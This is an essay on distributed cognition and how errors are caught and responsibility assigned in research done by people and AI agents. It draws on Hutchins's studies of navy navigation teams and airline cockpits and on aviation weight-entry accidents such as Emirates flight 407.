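# Errors and Responsibility in Research Done Jointly by People and AI

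## What distributed cognition is and why it matters for research with AI

Distributed cognition is the view that a system of people and artefacts can carry out a thinking task and be studied as a single unit. Cognitive scientists developed it from the 1980s onwards by watching crews on ships and in airliners, where the outcome depends on several people and their instruments together. Scientific research has long worked partly in this way, and it does so more now that AI agents (language models that use tools and work through many steps with little supervision) write code, run analyses and review each other's output. When a result produced by such a system is wrong, it can be hard to tell where the error came from, and harder to tell who should have noticed it.

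Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent whether a lake has been warming. The agent writes a script that reads ten years of sensor data, drops the days with failed readings and fits a trend. A second model reviews the written analysis and finds the reasoning sound. The researcher looks at the figure, approves it and publishes. A year later, a reader downloads the raw file and finds that the sensor failed mostly in cold weather, and more often as it aged. The script had therefore dropped more cold days from the later years, which created most of the apparent warming.

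The script caused most of the error, but the ageing sensor and a request that did not mention gaps in the data also contributed. Each has some causal responsibility, meaning that its behaviour made a difference to the outcome, whether or not it deserves blame. The second model might have caught the error, but the laboratory's software engineer had set up the review so that the model received only the text. The researcher had the raw file and could have caught the error by counting the rows. The researcher is also accountable for the result, despite having written none of the code. Accountability is the duty to explain a result, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Someone who asks only whose fault the error was will tend to give one name for all of this, which may not help much, because blaming the researcher does not fix the review step, and the paper would still need correcting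 after that step was repaired.

### Following information from one form to the next

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, name two principles that set the theory apart from other accounts of thinking. One is that the unit of analysis should include whatever elements work together to perform a cognitive process, rather than stop at one person's skin or skull. The unit can be a ship's bridge or an airline cockpit, though they write that the boundary of the individual is sometimes exactly right.

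Their other principle is about what can count as part of the process. On their account, memory in a cockpit includes what the pilots recall, what they say to each other, and what they do with the objects in front of them. For example, pilots routinely display the test pattern on the weather radar to remind themselves that a final fuel transfer is in progress. A psychologist who tested only the pilots' recall would miss this use of the radar, and an engineer redesigning the radar might miss it too.

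A cognitive process can spread across the members of a group, between people and the things around them, and through time, so that the product of an earlier step changes what happens later. Researchers study such a process by following the information in it. Hollan and colleagues describe cognition in terms of trajectories along which information moves and changes form. These forms are called representations, and they include anything that holds information or passes it on, such as a spoken number, a mark on a dial, a file or a memory. Hollan and colleagues also suggest that social organisation is itself a kind of cognitive architecture, because it largely determines how information flows through a group.

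In the lake study, the water temperature becomes a voltage, then a line in a log file, a row in a table, a slope, a sentence and finally an approval. The gaps are visible in the log file but not in the table. Everything after the table is consistent, so a reviewer who starts there, human or model, can check carefully and still find nothing wrong. This seems to me the most useful thing the theory offers here, and it doesn't require believing that a laboratory literally thinks.

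It is enough to accept the weaker claim that the quality of the outcome depends on how the parts are arranged as well as on the parts themselves. Hutchins reached this claim through fieldwork on navy ships, where no single navigator's abilities determined the important outcomes.

In research, the unit of analysis is the joint system, meaning the people, AI models, tools and procedures that together produce a result. In the lake study, this system includes the researcher, both models, the sensor, the script and the engineer's rule about what the reviewing model receives. It excludes the reader, who had no part in producing the result and found the error only after it had left the system.

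### What counts as a check

Verification means comparing a result with something that could show it to be wrong. By that standard, the second model's review was hardly verification, because nothing in the text could have exposed the missing days. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), which describes software for running scientific agents, distinguishes three levels of validity that help explain why. Structural validity means that the data have the declared form, procedural verifiability means that the steps can be checked against a protocol, and scientific validity means that the evidence and its interpretation answer the research question. The lake study meets the structural standard, and also the procedural one if the protocol allowed the script to drop failed readings, but it does not meet the scientific standard.

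Some writers use the word differently. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, propose a condition for responsibly presenting a claim g as warranted:

P(g) = 1 ⇒ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅

Here P(g) = 1 means that someone presents the claim as warranted, V(g) = 1 means that the required human-controlled examination is complete, and R(g) is the set of identifiable people who take responsibility. A separate quantity, O(g), runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much of the work people and language models each did, but it does not affect the condition. This usefully separates the producer, the examination and the responsible person. But V(g) = 1 means that a process has finished, which Stoyanov and Ilieva say does not guarantee truth. They require an examination appropriate to the claim, and would presumably say that the lake study never had one. The difficulty is that the researcher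 did not know to examine the raw file.

An independent check is one that does not fail for the same reason as the work it checks. Its value can be measured by the undetected error rate, the share of final outputs that still contain an error after all checks. Suppose 10% of analyses contain an error and each reviewer misses 30% of the errors. One reviewer reduces the rate to 3%. Two reviewers whose misses are unrelated reduce it to 0.9%. If the second reviewer misses everything the first missed, the rate stays at 3%.

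AI reviewers seem to be less independent of one another than their number suggests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a finding that a panel of nine model judges can be worth about two independent votes. If the same held for finding errors, nine reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would together miss about 9%, compared with about two in 100,000 if they were fully independent. Using models from different developers helps but does not remove the correlation between their errors. It would not have helped in the lake example, because any model given only the text would still have lacked the missing days.

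A check can also become out of date. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns that agents sometimes change data that a researcher has already verified, which affects every later step. The researcher then correctly remembers checking a file that is now wrong. One remedy is to rerun automated tests after each change.

### Who sets the question, who does the work and who checks it

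The way people and AI divide research work varies widely in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so they were still steering the work while it was under way.

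In *VerifiedLab* (2026), a system for materials research, a human sets the goal, a lead agent recruits specialist agents and a critic, and the accepted proposal goes back to the human. In Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent formulates the question and carries out the study. A model of a different family then repeats the work from the stored records and reviews it, after which the agent revises its paper. The person writes only one or two sentences that set the research area, but over 13 development runs, changes to those sentences coincided with large shifts in what the papers were about. A person who writes very little can still have considerable causal responsibility for the result.

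The swarm experiment by Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, shows how human checking can fall behind when AI agents produce research quickly. They gave large groups of agents a scope and access to the literature and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. The agents chose the problems, and an agent with no memory of the work had to review each result. Within weeks, the agents had material for 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes. At three working days per item, which the researchers consider short for a careful check, a human review would take about 160 working days.

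In the part they have checked, they found no major scientific error, and agents had found and corrected every known error before any person looked. In one case, the agents had built a program that produced lower bounds for optimisation problems, with certificates that a separate program could check, and reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. An agent later audited the work and found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. After the repair, 188 of the old records passed, and a new run certified 203 problems. The audit found faulty justifications but did not show that any of the bounds were false. This is a good result for agent review, but without a human review of the same material, nobody can say what the agents missed.

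*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger trial, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied hardware, budgets and topics, and were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. The agents wrote the studies, reviewed each other's work, and kept a ledger that tied each of 1.92 million numbers in the studies to the output file it came from. Such a ledger lets a reviewer trace a slope to the file that produced it, but it would reveal the missing days only if it went back to the raw log.

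Ordinary researchers feel the same shift on a smaller scale. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 637 scientists in the United States and Britain reported saving about seven hours a week with AI. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output. The 17 scientists interviewed for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by the AI research institute Ai2, wanted to check not only the final answer but also which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and which files it had opened.

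People outside the joint system usually have less information, so the reader who caught the error about the lake was lucky to find the raw file. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Noble (2026) points out in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* that peer reviewers cannot verify AI models by reproducing them and so depend on the authors' descriptions. According to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), no major journal requires authors to submit traces of what their agents did.

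### What ship and cockpit crews can teach, and where the comparison fails

Studies of crews offer a method for locating checks. An analyst lists the representations in order and marks each point where a person or device compares one with another. For each comparison, the analyst asks where the two representations came from, whether a single fault could have corrupted both, and whether the comparison happens early enough for anyone to act on it. The method does not depend on what the parts are made of, so it also applies to a laboratory where half the parts are language models.

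The studies' findings about people apply less well to AI. Crew members train on the job, and Hutchins's work on ships documented learning in both individuals and the organisation. An AI agent corrected today may repeat the mistake tomorrow unless someone writes the correction into its instructions or the developer retrains the model. A watch system can allow for fatigue in a crew. Models do not tire, but if a laboratory runs a thousand copies of one, they all share the same weaknesses.

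A captain can also judge roughly what a sailor can do from rank and experience, whereas a model's success at one task is a poor guide to what it can do at the next. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures in which agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models. A laboratory that decided where to check a model's work by assuming it had the same strengths as a junior colleague would probably put some checks in the wrong place.

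The comparison fails most clearly on discipline. An officer who signs off a bad position can lose a post, and a referee who accepts flawed work can lose some reputation. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI research agents cannot bear moral responsibility for their contributions, and that the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what the agents did and answer for the research. Stoyanov and Ilieva argue that spreading cognitive work across a system does not settle who is morally responsible for it. An agent can cause or catch an error, but people and institutions still have the duty to explain and correct the result.

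Gusev and Bernal Neira think a measured record can partly serve the purpose for AI reviewers that reputation serves for human ones. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that agents had accepted and publish the error rate. That would give a laboratory grounds for relying on the model the experts had audited, but they would have to repeat the audit each time the developer replaced it.

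## A ship's navigation team: many errors made, few that get through

In the 1980s, when a US Navy ship entered harbour, a team on the bridge worked out the ship's position every few minutes with telescopic sights, an intercom, a logbook and a paper chart. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins went to sea with several of these teams. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) writes that he set out to study how individuals think at work, and realised only after his first period aboard how much of the thinking they did together. He then took the whole team as his unit of analysis. Team members often made mistakes, but the ships still went where they were supposed to go.

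### One position fix

*Review Symposium* (Bazerman, 1996) describes the procedure aboard the ship that Hutchins calls the *Palau*. Up to ten people took part, and they usually repeated the cycle every three minutes. They began with three landmarks on the chart, such as a lighthouse, a pier and a tank. An observer stood on each side of the ship with an alidade, a sight that shows the compass direction it points in. When a voice on the intercom gave the signal, the observers took the landmarks' bearings and reported them by intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who wrote each number in the log and repeated it aloud. The plotter set the number on a protractor with a long arm, laid the arm against the landmark on the chart and drew a pencil line. The ship should be somewhere on that line, which navigators call a line of position.

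A single bearing therefore passes through at least five forms: the number on the scale, the spoken report, the log entry, the angle on the protractor and the line. An observer can sight the wrong tower or misread the scale, the recorder can mishear a digit, and the plotter can set the arm badly. To prevent confusion over landmarks, the US navigation manual, *The American Practical Navigator*, tells the whole team to use the same name for each one.

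The cycle also gives the team several ways to check a fix. One crew member measures the depth of the water at the same moment, and the team can compare it with the depth on the chart. The plotter can also predict the next position from the ship's heading and speed, a method called dead reckoning, and a fix far from the prediction is suspicious. The three-minute interval makes this easy. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, explains that the distance covered in three minutes, divided by 100, is roughly the speed in knots. This works for distances in yards, so a ship that has moved 1,500 yards is making about 15 knots.

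According to the manual, a civilian navigator often takes and plots the bearings alone and keeps no written record of them. With fewer handovers, a number has fewer chances to change, but nobody else hears it and nobody can look it up later.

### Why the team draws a third line

Two lines of position are enough to locate a ship, but they cross at a point even if one of them is wrong. Cotter (1961) says in *The Cocked Hat* that few navigators would therefore rely on two bearings, and that they customarily take a third as a check. If all the bearings are right, the three lines meet at a point. In practice they usually form a small triangle, which sailors call a cocked hat, and a bad bearing makes it larger.

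Suppose an observer misreads by 1 degree the bearing of a lighthouse 5 nautical miles away. A nautical mile is 1,852 metres, so at the ship the line moves sideways by

5 × 1,852 m × sin 1° ≈ 162 m

The other two lines still cross at the ship's true position, and the wrong line misses that point by about 162 metres. If the lines meet at 60 degrees, they form a triangle with sides of about 187 metres (162 ÷ sin 60°). On a 1:20,000 chart, each side is about 9 millimetres long, which a plotter can hardly overlook. With only the bad bearing and one good one, the plotted position would have been 187 metres from the ship, and the chart would have shown no sign of the error.

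The plotter can't tell from the triangle which line is wrong, and the triangle is a poor guide to the ship's position. In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a critical review of Hutchins's book, Shalizi (1998) places the ship somewhere inside the triangle, as does Bazerman. Cotter shows that it is more likely to be outside. Each of the three lines can err to the left or to the right, which makes eight combinations, and only two of them put the ship inside. If all eight are equally likely, the chance that the ship is inside is one in four, whatever the size of the errors. A large triangle is therefore a reason to take the bearings again. Cotter also describes navigators who ignore the third line, and hopes they are very few.

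There is one arrangement of landmarks in which the third line gives no warning. The scale on each observer's sight takes its direction from the ship's gyrocompass. If the compass reads 1 degree high, every line on the chart turns by 1 degree about its landmark, in the same direction. Usually this opens up a triangle. But suppose that the ship and all three landmarks lie on a single circle. When a line turns about a point on a circle, the place where it cuts the circle again moves along by an amount that depends only on the angle of the turn. All three lines originally cut the circle at the ship, so after the turn they all cut it at the same new point. The distance between this false fix and the ship is

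d = D sin e

where D is the diameter of the circle and e is the compass error. With a diameter of 5 nautical miles and an error of 1 degree, the fix is again about 162 metres out, but this time the three lines meet perfectly.

The third bearing is an independent check on an observer's slip, but it may not reveal a compass error. Cotter recommends avoiding landmarks that lie on or near a circle that passes through the ship. According to Starpath's *Bearing Fix Accuracy*, three bearings about 120 degrees apart cancel a constant error. The team can also test the compass by sighting along two aligned marks whose direction is printed on the chart. Depth soundings and radar distances help too, because neither depends on the compass. The American manual calls for naval teams to keep a second plot, mostly from radar, with its own record book. It also warns against relying on any single navigation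 system, as the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did with satellite navigation in 1995.

### Errors aboard real ships

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on several ships during real operations. They took notes throughout, made extensive audio recordings on two ships, and recorded both audio and video on another. All the teams did their job satisfactorily, although their members made errors at a surprisingly high rate. The teams themselves detected and corrected virtually all of these errors, so someone who saw only the finished plot would not have suspected that there had been many.

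The error rate is high partly because people get tired and distracted. Another reason, according to Seifert and Hutchins, is that a navigation team has to train its own replacements while it navigates. Experienced members leave, novices arrive, and much of the job can only be learned by doing it with the others. The team will always include somebody still making beginners' mistakes, so it needs to be good at catching them.

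*Learning from Error* doesn't count the errors made or corrected, so the rate of undetected errors can't be calculated from it. Any error that both the crew and the two researchers missed would also be missing from their account. Shalizi objects that Hutchins's evidence covers one task aboard a couple of ships, in an organisation that has had centuries to refine its methods. That makes navy crews a poor sample of human groups, but it is also a reason to look closely at how they arrange their checks.

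### Four conditions for noticing an error

Seifert and Hutchins conclude that a person needs access, knowledge or expectation, attention and perspective to detect an error.

Access means being able to observe the faulty behaviour or some sign of it. Team members noticed many errors by watching and listening to the people around them, including people whose work was not their responsibility. A researcher who receives a two-page summary from an AI agent has much less access. The deleted rows and the abandoned first analysis may still be in the agent's working files, but the researcher cannot notice anything wrong with them unless the agent shares them.

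The person must also know how the process works, or at least have some expectation about its result. A researcher who has spent years measuring lakes would question a reported warming of three degrees in a decade, but someone from another field might accept it.

Attention is often the scarcest of the four. Seifert and Hutchins expect people under the stress of a heavy workload to make more errors and have less time to watch each other. An AI agent doesn't suffer from stress, but it can easily produce more than its reader has time to examine. The two Purdue researchers who ran the agent swarm lacked the time to check its work, though they had the files and the expertise.

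Perspective is about what a person uses the information for. A bearing observer can do the job while treating a bearing as three digits on a scale. Seifert and Hutchins compare such observers to meter readers, and found that they often missed errors in their own reports that they could have recognised by thinking about the direction. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction on the chart, where a wrong number may send the line across dry land. A researcher can get a perspective like the plotter's by using an agent's estimate in a separate calculation, such as working out how much heat the lake must have absorbed.

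Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing observers the full compass circle instead of a small part of the scale, to remind them that the number is a direction. But they also warn that an observer who knows which bearings are plausible may start to read the expected number off the scale, which makes the report less useful as a check on the team's expectations.

### Careers that follow the data

Novices on these ships start with the simplest jobs, gathering readings, and later move on to jobs that process them. By the time sailors become plotters, they have usually taken bearings themselves, so when they receive a faulty one, they know how someone could have produced it. Seifert and Hutchins point out that a navigation system doesn't have to work this way, and that nobody seems to have designed it with error detection in mind.

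In one example of how this knowledge helps, a ship was directly west of the harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four times that distance from the harbour entrance. A more experienced quartermaster saw at once that the ship could not sail all the way to that mark and return in time.

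Suppose the ship makes 10 knots and is 10 miles out at noon. The novice's mark is 40 miles from the harbour, and the ship would reach it at 1500 and get back at 1900. The correct method is to subtract the one hour needed to return from the present position, then halve the remaining three hours, so the ship can sail west for an hour and a half before turning back. The novice had worked out how far out a ship could be at noon and still get home by 1600, which is a sensible answer to a different question. An expert who recognises this can explain the mistake as well as correct it.

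Junior researchers in many laboratories have learned in a similar order, collecting and cleaning data before supervising anyone else's analysis. If AI agents take over the early steps, the next generation of supervisors may have full access to an agent's files without knowing how a failing sensor behaves or what a careless merge does to a table. The loss would be hard to see until today's senior researchers begin to retire, because they did those steps themselves and can still catch the errors. By then, a laboratory may long since have concluded that its checking worked well.

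Doing the early steps by hand may also help less with diagnosing an agent's errors than with diagnosing a novice's. The quartermaster could guess what the novice was thinking, probably because beginners tend to make familiar mistakes. But a language model can fail at a step that no trained person would find difficult.

Juniors could still learn a good deal from others' errors. Seifert and Hutchins found that novices learned by watching and taking part in corrections, provided that the work was within their "horizon of observation", the range of other people's work they could see or hear. When agents correct each other's errors before any person looks, as they did in the Purdue experiment, the results improve but a student has nothing to watch. A laboratory could have juniors redo a sample of the agents' early steps and study the corrections in the logs, though this would take up some of the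 time the agents save.

### The evaluator, and what checking costs

On some ships, one qualified navigator, called the evaluator, monitors how the team works and how well the plotted position fits the physical world, but takes no part in the computation. Seifert and Hutchins think the team would not reliably pay attention to that fit without the evaluator. They see a ship's captain and the senior captain in an airline cockpit as playing a similar role. The evaluator needs access to the work as well as the result, unlike a reviewer who receives only a finished text.

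The arrangement has drawbacks. A skilled navigator who is evaluating cannot also take bearings or plot, so less skilled people may do those jobs and make more errors. The evaluator may also find an error much later than someone who checked each step while doing it. There is no general answer to whether the best person on a team should do the work or watch it, and Seifert and Hutchins say they know of no way to quantify the trade-off.

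The other conditions for catching errors also have drawbacks. People who can see and hear each other's work are more easily distracted by it. Overlapping knowledge requires the navy to train several people in the same skill. Even a successful correction may teach very little, because the person who notices an error is usually busy with another task and may have time only for a complaint or a demand to do better.

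### When more communication makes a group worse

Overhearing one another can help a team catch errors. Hutchins used a computer simulation to test whether more communication is always better. He built small artificial neural networks, each representing a person interpreting ambiguous evidence. Each network tended to settle on one coherent interpretation and then give too little weight to evidence against it, a form of confirmation bias. He then let the networks influence one another and gradually increased the strength of that influence.

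Networks that could not communicate reached different interpretations if they differed in their background knowledge, evidence or starting beliefs. *Cognition in the Wild* reports that as persuasiveness increased, groups of networks quickly settled on one of the available interpretations and then responded only a little to further evidence. A group can thus be less responsive to new evidence than any of its members. Hutchins was cautious about whether communication among real people is ever rich enough to cause this, but he cites a 1982 study in which groups of witnesses to a crime described the suspect more completely than individuals did, while also adding significantly more incorrect details.

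Smart and Shadbolt (2012), in *Dynamics of Team Sensemaking*, ran a similar simulation with four agents that had to decide whether an animal was a cat or a bird. The group's initial evidence favoured a cat by 1.7 to 0.7, but every agent started out expecting a bird. When they did not communicate, two agents decided on a cat, one was undecided and one chose a bird. When they communicated at every step, all four quickly chose the bird. Agents that talked only during the first five of thirty steps also converged on the bird, while agents that talked only in steps 16 to 20 ended up much as if they had never talked. A plausible explanation is that the agents treated one shared expectation as four separate pieces of evidence. But the same thing happened when they exchanged only their beliefs about features such as fur and feathers, so Smart and Shadbolt doubt that the expectation explains everything.

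Hutchins's network models show that a group can go wrong through its pattern of communication even when no member becomes less competent. The models are too simple to predict what a real crew will do, and Shalizi thinks they add nothing to the book's argument. But they do suggest letting reviewers reach their own conclusions before they talk, as a precaution.

Later modelling by philosophers of science qualifies the lesson about confirmation bias. In their simulations, agents choose repeatedly between two options, one of which pays off slightly more often, and share their results with their neighbours. An agent accepts a neighbour's result with probability

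p = λ^t

where λ is how likely the result seemed to the agent beforehand and t measures intolerance. With t = 0, agents accept everything. With t = 1, an agent accepts a result that it considered 5% likely only 5% of the time. Groups with this moderate bias settled on the better option more often than unbiased groups did, because stubborn agents kept testing an option that the others would have abandoned after a run of bad luck. *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving* (2023) describes a related benefit when agents are reluctant to copy solutions that are only slightly better than their own.

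However, biased groups took longer to agree, sometimes far longer, and the benefit disappeared when the bias was strong. If agents discarded every result below some threshold of likelihood, the group often split into camps that could no longer learn from each other, and fewer agents ended up with the right belief. A reviewer who is slow to give up a minority view may therefore help a group, as long as contrary evidence can still change their mind.

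None of these simulations used language models, which may respond differently to how a group is connected. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) cites experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Changing who was connected to whom did not affect cooperation among language-model agents the way it typically does among people. To find out whether its AI reviewers agree too early, a laboratory would have to test them, for example by giving them work with known errors and comparing what they find before and after they see each other's comments.

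## Landing speeds in an airliner cockpit: checks assigned in advance

Many corrections aboard the navy ships happened because somebody overheard a mistake. Airline crews overhear each other too, but their procedures also state who must compare which numbers, at what point in the flight and often in what words. Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, follows one small task governed by such procedures aboard the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet: finding the right landing speeds and keeping them available until the crew needs them. Hutchins is a qualified commercial pilot and had watched more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit.

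### From a weight to four marks on a dial

An airliner's wing is designed for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats at the front of the wing and flaps at the back, in stages, as the aircraft slows. Each stage has a minimum safe speed. If the aircraft flies well below that speed, the wing stalls, meaning it no longer produces enough lift. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew must calculate them for every flight.

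The pilot who is not flying does this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is relatively little else to do. A display on the centre panel shows the weight, which in Hutchins's example is 121,600 pounds. The pilot takes a booklet of printed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, opens it at the card for 122,000 and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 knots with only the slats out, and 152 knots with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees.

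The pilot who is not flying reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot repeats them. Each pilot slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of their own airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128. Ten to fifteen minutes later, when the needle nears the marker at 227, the flying pilot calls for the first extension and the other pilot moves the lever. On the final approach, the pilot who is not flying reads out the checklist item "Flight instruments and bugs". Each pilot compares the markers on the two dials with each other and with the card, and answers that they are set and cross-checked.

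### Why Hutchins says that the cockpit remembers

Hutchins calls this process the cockpit's memory. He means that the crew creates a record inside the cockpit, keeps it, and later uses it to organise what they do. The booklet works as a long-term memory, because it holds the speeds for every weight and stays valid for the life of the aircraft. The markers hold the speeds for a single approach. The pilots probably remember some of the speeds too, but they don't need to, because once the markers are in place they can see that the needle is close to one without recalling or even reading a speed.

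Hutchins argues that the markers replace a memory task with an easier one, judging the position of a needle. He disagrees with the common description of them as memory aids, because a pilot's memory is no better with them than without them. Pilots also use a separate marker, for the target speed, in a way its designers did not intend. It is about ten knots wide at its base, so when the needle points at any part of it, the pilot can tell that the speed is within five knots of the target. The engineers chose that width to make the marker easy to find and to keep it from ever hiding more than one large tick on the scale.

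Hutchins's definition is broad enough to count a shopping list as part of a kitchen's memory. A sceptic could object that the pilots have merely written something down, but that dispute is partly about a word. Whatever we call it, the pilots don't need to remember the speeds to land correctly, and excellent memories may not stop them from landing too slowly if one of them opens the booklet at the wrong page.

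### What each comparison can catch

In all his flights, Hutchins never saw a crew fail to compute and set the speeds. His account is a stylised one, based largely on an airline's operations manual, so it shows where a crew could notice an error but not how often crews do. These are the opportunities:

| When | What a pilot can compare | Could it expose a wrong card? |
|---|---|---|
| Any time after the card is in place | The weight printed on the card with the weight display | Yes |
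| Any time | The speeds with those the pilot expects at this weight | Perhaps |
| During the read-back | The speeds the flying pilot repeats with those on the card | No |
| While setting the markers | One dial with the card, the spoken speeds or the other dial | No |
| When the slats first come out | The first marker on one dial with that on the other | Only if a pilot also looks at the weight |
| At each call for flaps | The current speed with the markers | No |
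| During the final checklist | Each dial with the other dial and with the card | No |
| At 500 feet, and whenever the speed is more than five knots off | The needle with the target speed | No |

Most of these comparisons test copies of one number. Suppose the pilot opens the booklet at 102,000 pounds instead of 122,000. The speed at which a wing stalls varies with the square root of the weight, so the card would give a landing speed of roughly

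128 × √(102,000 ÷ 122,000) ≈ 117 knots

All eight markers would match the card and each other, so both pilots could truthfully answer "set and cross-checked" even though the aircraft would come in about 11 knots too slow.

The card shows the aircraft weight it applies to at the bottom, and the weight display is only a few inches above it, so pilots could see the mistake at a glance. But the checklist item doesn't require them to compare the two weights. Hutchins thinks that they may do so during some other check, depending on how much time they have and whether they feel that things are going well. If the display itself were wrong, they could notice only from their sense of the usual speeds and the behaviour of the aircraft.

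Hutchins's later NASA report, *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, says that error detection depends on comparing representations of the same thing that come from different sources or processes. One airline's procedure for changing altitude does this well. One pilot sets the new altitude in a window on the autopilot panel, announces it, and keeps pointing at the window until the other pilot reads the displayed number aloud. By Hutchins's count, this gives the crew eight opportunities to detect an error, compared with four in the standard procedure.

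He gives no figures for errors caught, but the procedure should help. Both pilots normally listen to air traffic control, so the second pilot has heard the instruction directly. By reading the window, that pilot also checks the number the autopilot will use, whereas repeating the first pilot's words would test only whether the second pilot had heard them.

### Emirates flight 407

On the night of 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people aboard was about to leave Melbourne for Dubai. The crew used a laptop to calculate the take-off speeds, which, like landing speeds, depend on weight. The first officer, who is the second pilot, meant to enter 362.9 tonnes but typed 262.9. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), traces what happened to that number.

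For the lower weight, the laptop gave 145 knots as the speed for raising the nose, instead of 161, and an engine setting much too low. The first officer copied the results onto the flight plan. The captain entered them into the aircraft's flight computer and read them back from it, while the first officer compared them with the flight plan. The two sets matched because both had come from the laptop.

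The flight computer, however, held the correct weight of 361.9 tonnes (the crew had added a tonne for late changes), and the airline's procedures contained five checks that could have exposed the difference from the weight in the laptop. The captain should have silently compared the laptop entries with the flight computer, but the cockpit was busy and he probably became distracted. The two pilots should then have compared the weights aloud, but did not. A little later, each should have compared them again silently. The investigators could not establish whether either did.

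Next, the first officer correctly read the weight from the flight computer and turned to the flight plan, where he had written 262.9. He said "326.9", corrected himself to 362.9, and changed the first 2 on the paper to a 3. He believed he had miscopied the number from the laptop.

The last check compared the laptop's and the flight computer's calculations of the "green dot" speed, which depends mainly on weight. The two values should have been within 2 knots of each other, but the flight computer gave 265 and the laptop had given 225. When the first officer read out 265, the captain hesitated and said "yes". The investigators suggest that he expected any difference to be in the last digit, which was 5 in both numbers.

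The nose was slow to rise and the tail struck the runway. The captain called for full thrust, and the aircraft left the ground only after passing the end of the runway. It hit a light and several antennas, but the crew dumped fuel and landed back at Melbourne.

This accident is more troubling than a wrong speed card would be. The crew compared the copies with each other, which could not have helped, and all five comparisons with a separate source failed. I think the altered digit is the most instructive part. The first officer had found the disagreement, but he corrected the copy without asking where the wrong number had come from. The paper then agreed with the flight computer, but the speeds were still wrong.

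The number of checks may have made each one weaker. The first officer had thought one of the laptop's results looked high, but he was distracted and trusted that later checks would catch any mistake. The ATSB also thinks three comparisons of the same weight within a short time may have seemed redundant. The pilots also could not easily tell that the results were unreasonable. Over the previous two months, the crew had flown at take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, and both pilots said the performance figures had become "just numbers".

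Other airlines have had such errors too. The ATSB cites studies that found at least one serious case a year over two decades, including the 2004 crash of a cargo flight at Halifax, Canada, that killed all seven crew members. After the Melbourne accident, Emirates put a second laptop in the cockpits that lacked one and required each pilot to calculate the take-off figures independently. Airbus developed software that compares the speeds a crew enters with limits based on the weight in the flight computer.

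### Two calculations from one spoken number

A second calculation helps only if the second pilot also finds the weight independently. In July 2024, a LATAM Boeing 777 with 398 people aboard struck its tail on the runway while taking off from Milan. The load sheet gave the correct weight without fuel, 219.5 tonnes. ANSV's *Accident Boeing B777-300ER, registration marks PT-MUG* (2026), the Italian investigators' final report, explains that the flight computer adds the fuel itself. But a training captain also added it in his head and got the total wrong. According to the Safety Critical Systems Club, he announced 228.8 tonnes when the aircraft weighed 328.4, and both pilots entered that number.

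Dubois reports in *LATAM 777 Tailstrike Due To Poor Pilot Cross-Check, Investigators Say* that the investigators blamed cursory cross-checks. But the pilots would not have found the error by comparing results based on the same spoken weight, however carefully they did so. One of them had to compare that weight with the total in the flight computer.

A similar mistake affected landing speeds on a flight to Kalgoorlie, Western Australia, in October 2010. ATSB's *Stickshaker activation* (2012) describes how the captain of a Boeing 717 read the weight of an essentially empty aircraft from the wrong line of the load sheet, and the copilot typed that weight into the flight computer. Before take-off, the captain had to compare the resulting weight with both the load sheet and the maximum permitted. The procedure's name and wording emphasised the maximum, which a weight that is too low will easily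 satisfy. The captain did not notice that the weight differed from the one on the load sheet.

Nobody was required to check the landing weight. The computer put it 9,415 kilograms too low and set an approach speed of 121 knots, when the aircraft needed 135. On two successive approaches, the controls shook to warn of a possible stall. The crew attributed the handling problems to turbulence. They increased their speed and landed on the third attempt.

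The airline then added the missing comparison. Before departure, the crew copies the expected landing weight from the load sheet onto a card. Before they set the approach speeds, one pilot reads the computer's landing weight aloud, and the other compares it with the card and says "landing weight checked". This should catch a misread line or a wrong digit, but it would not reveal a mistake in the load sheet itself.

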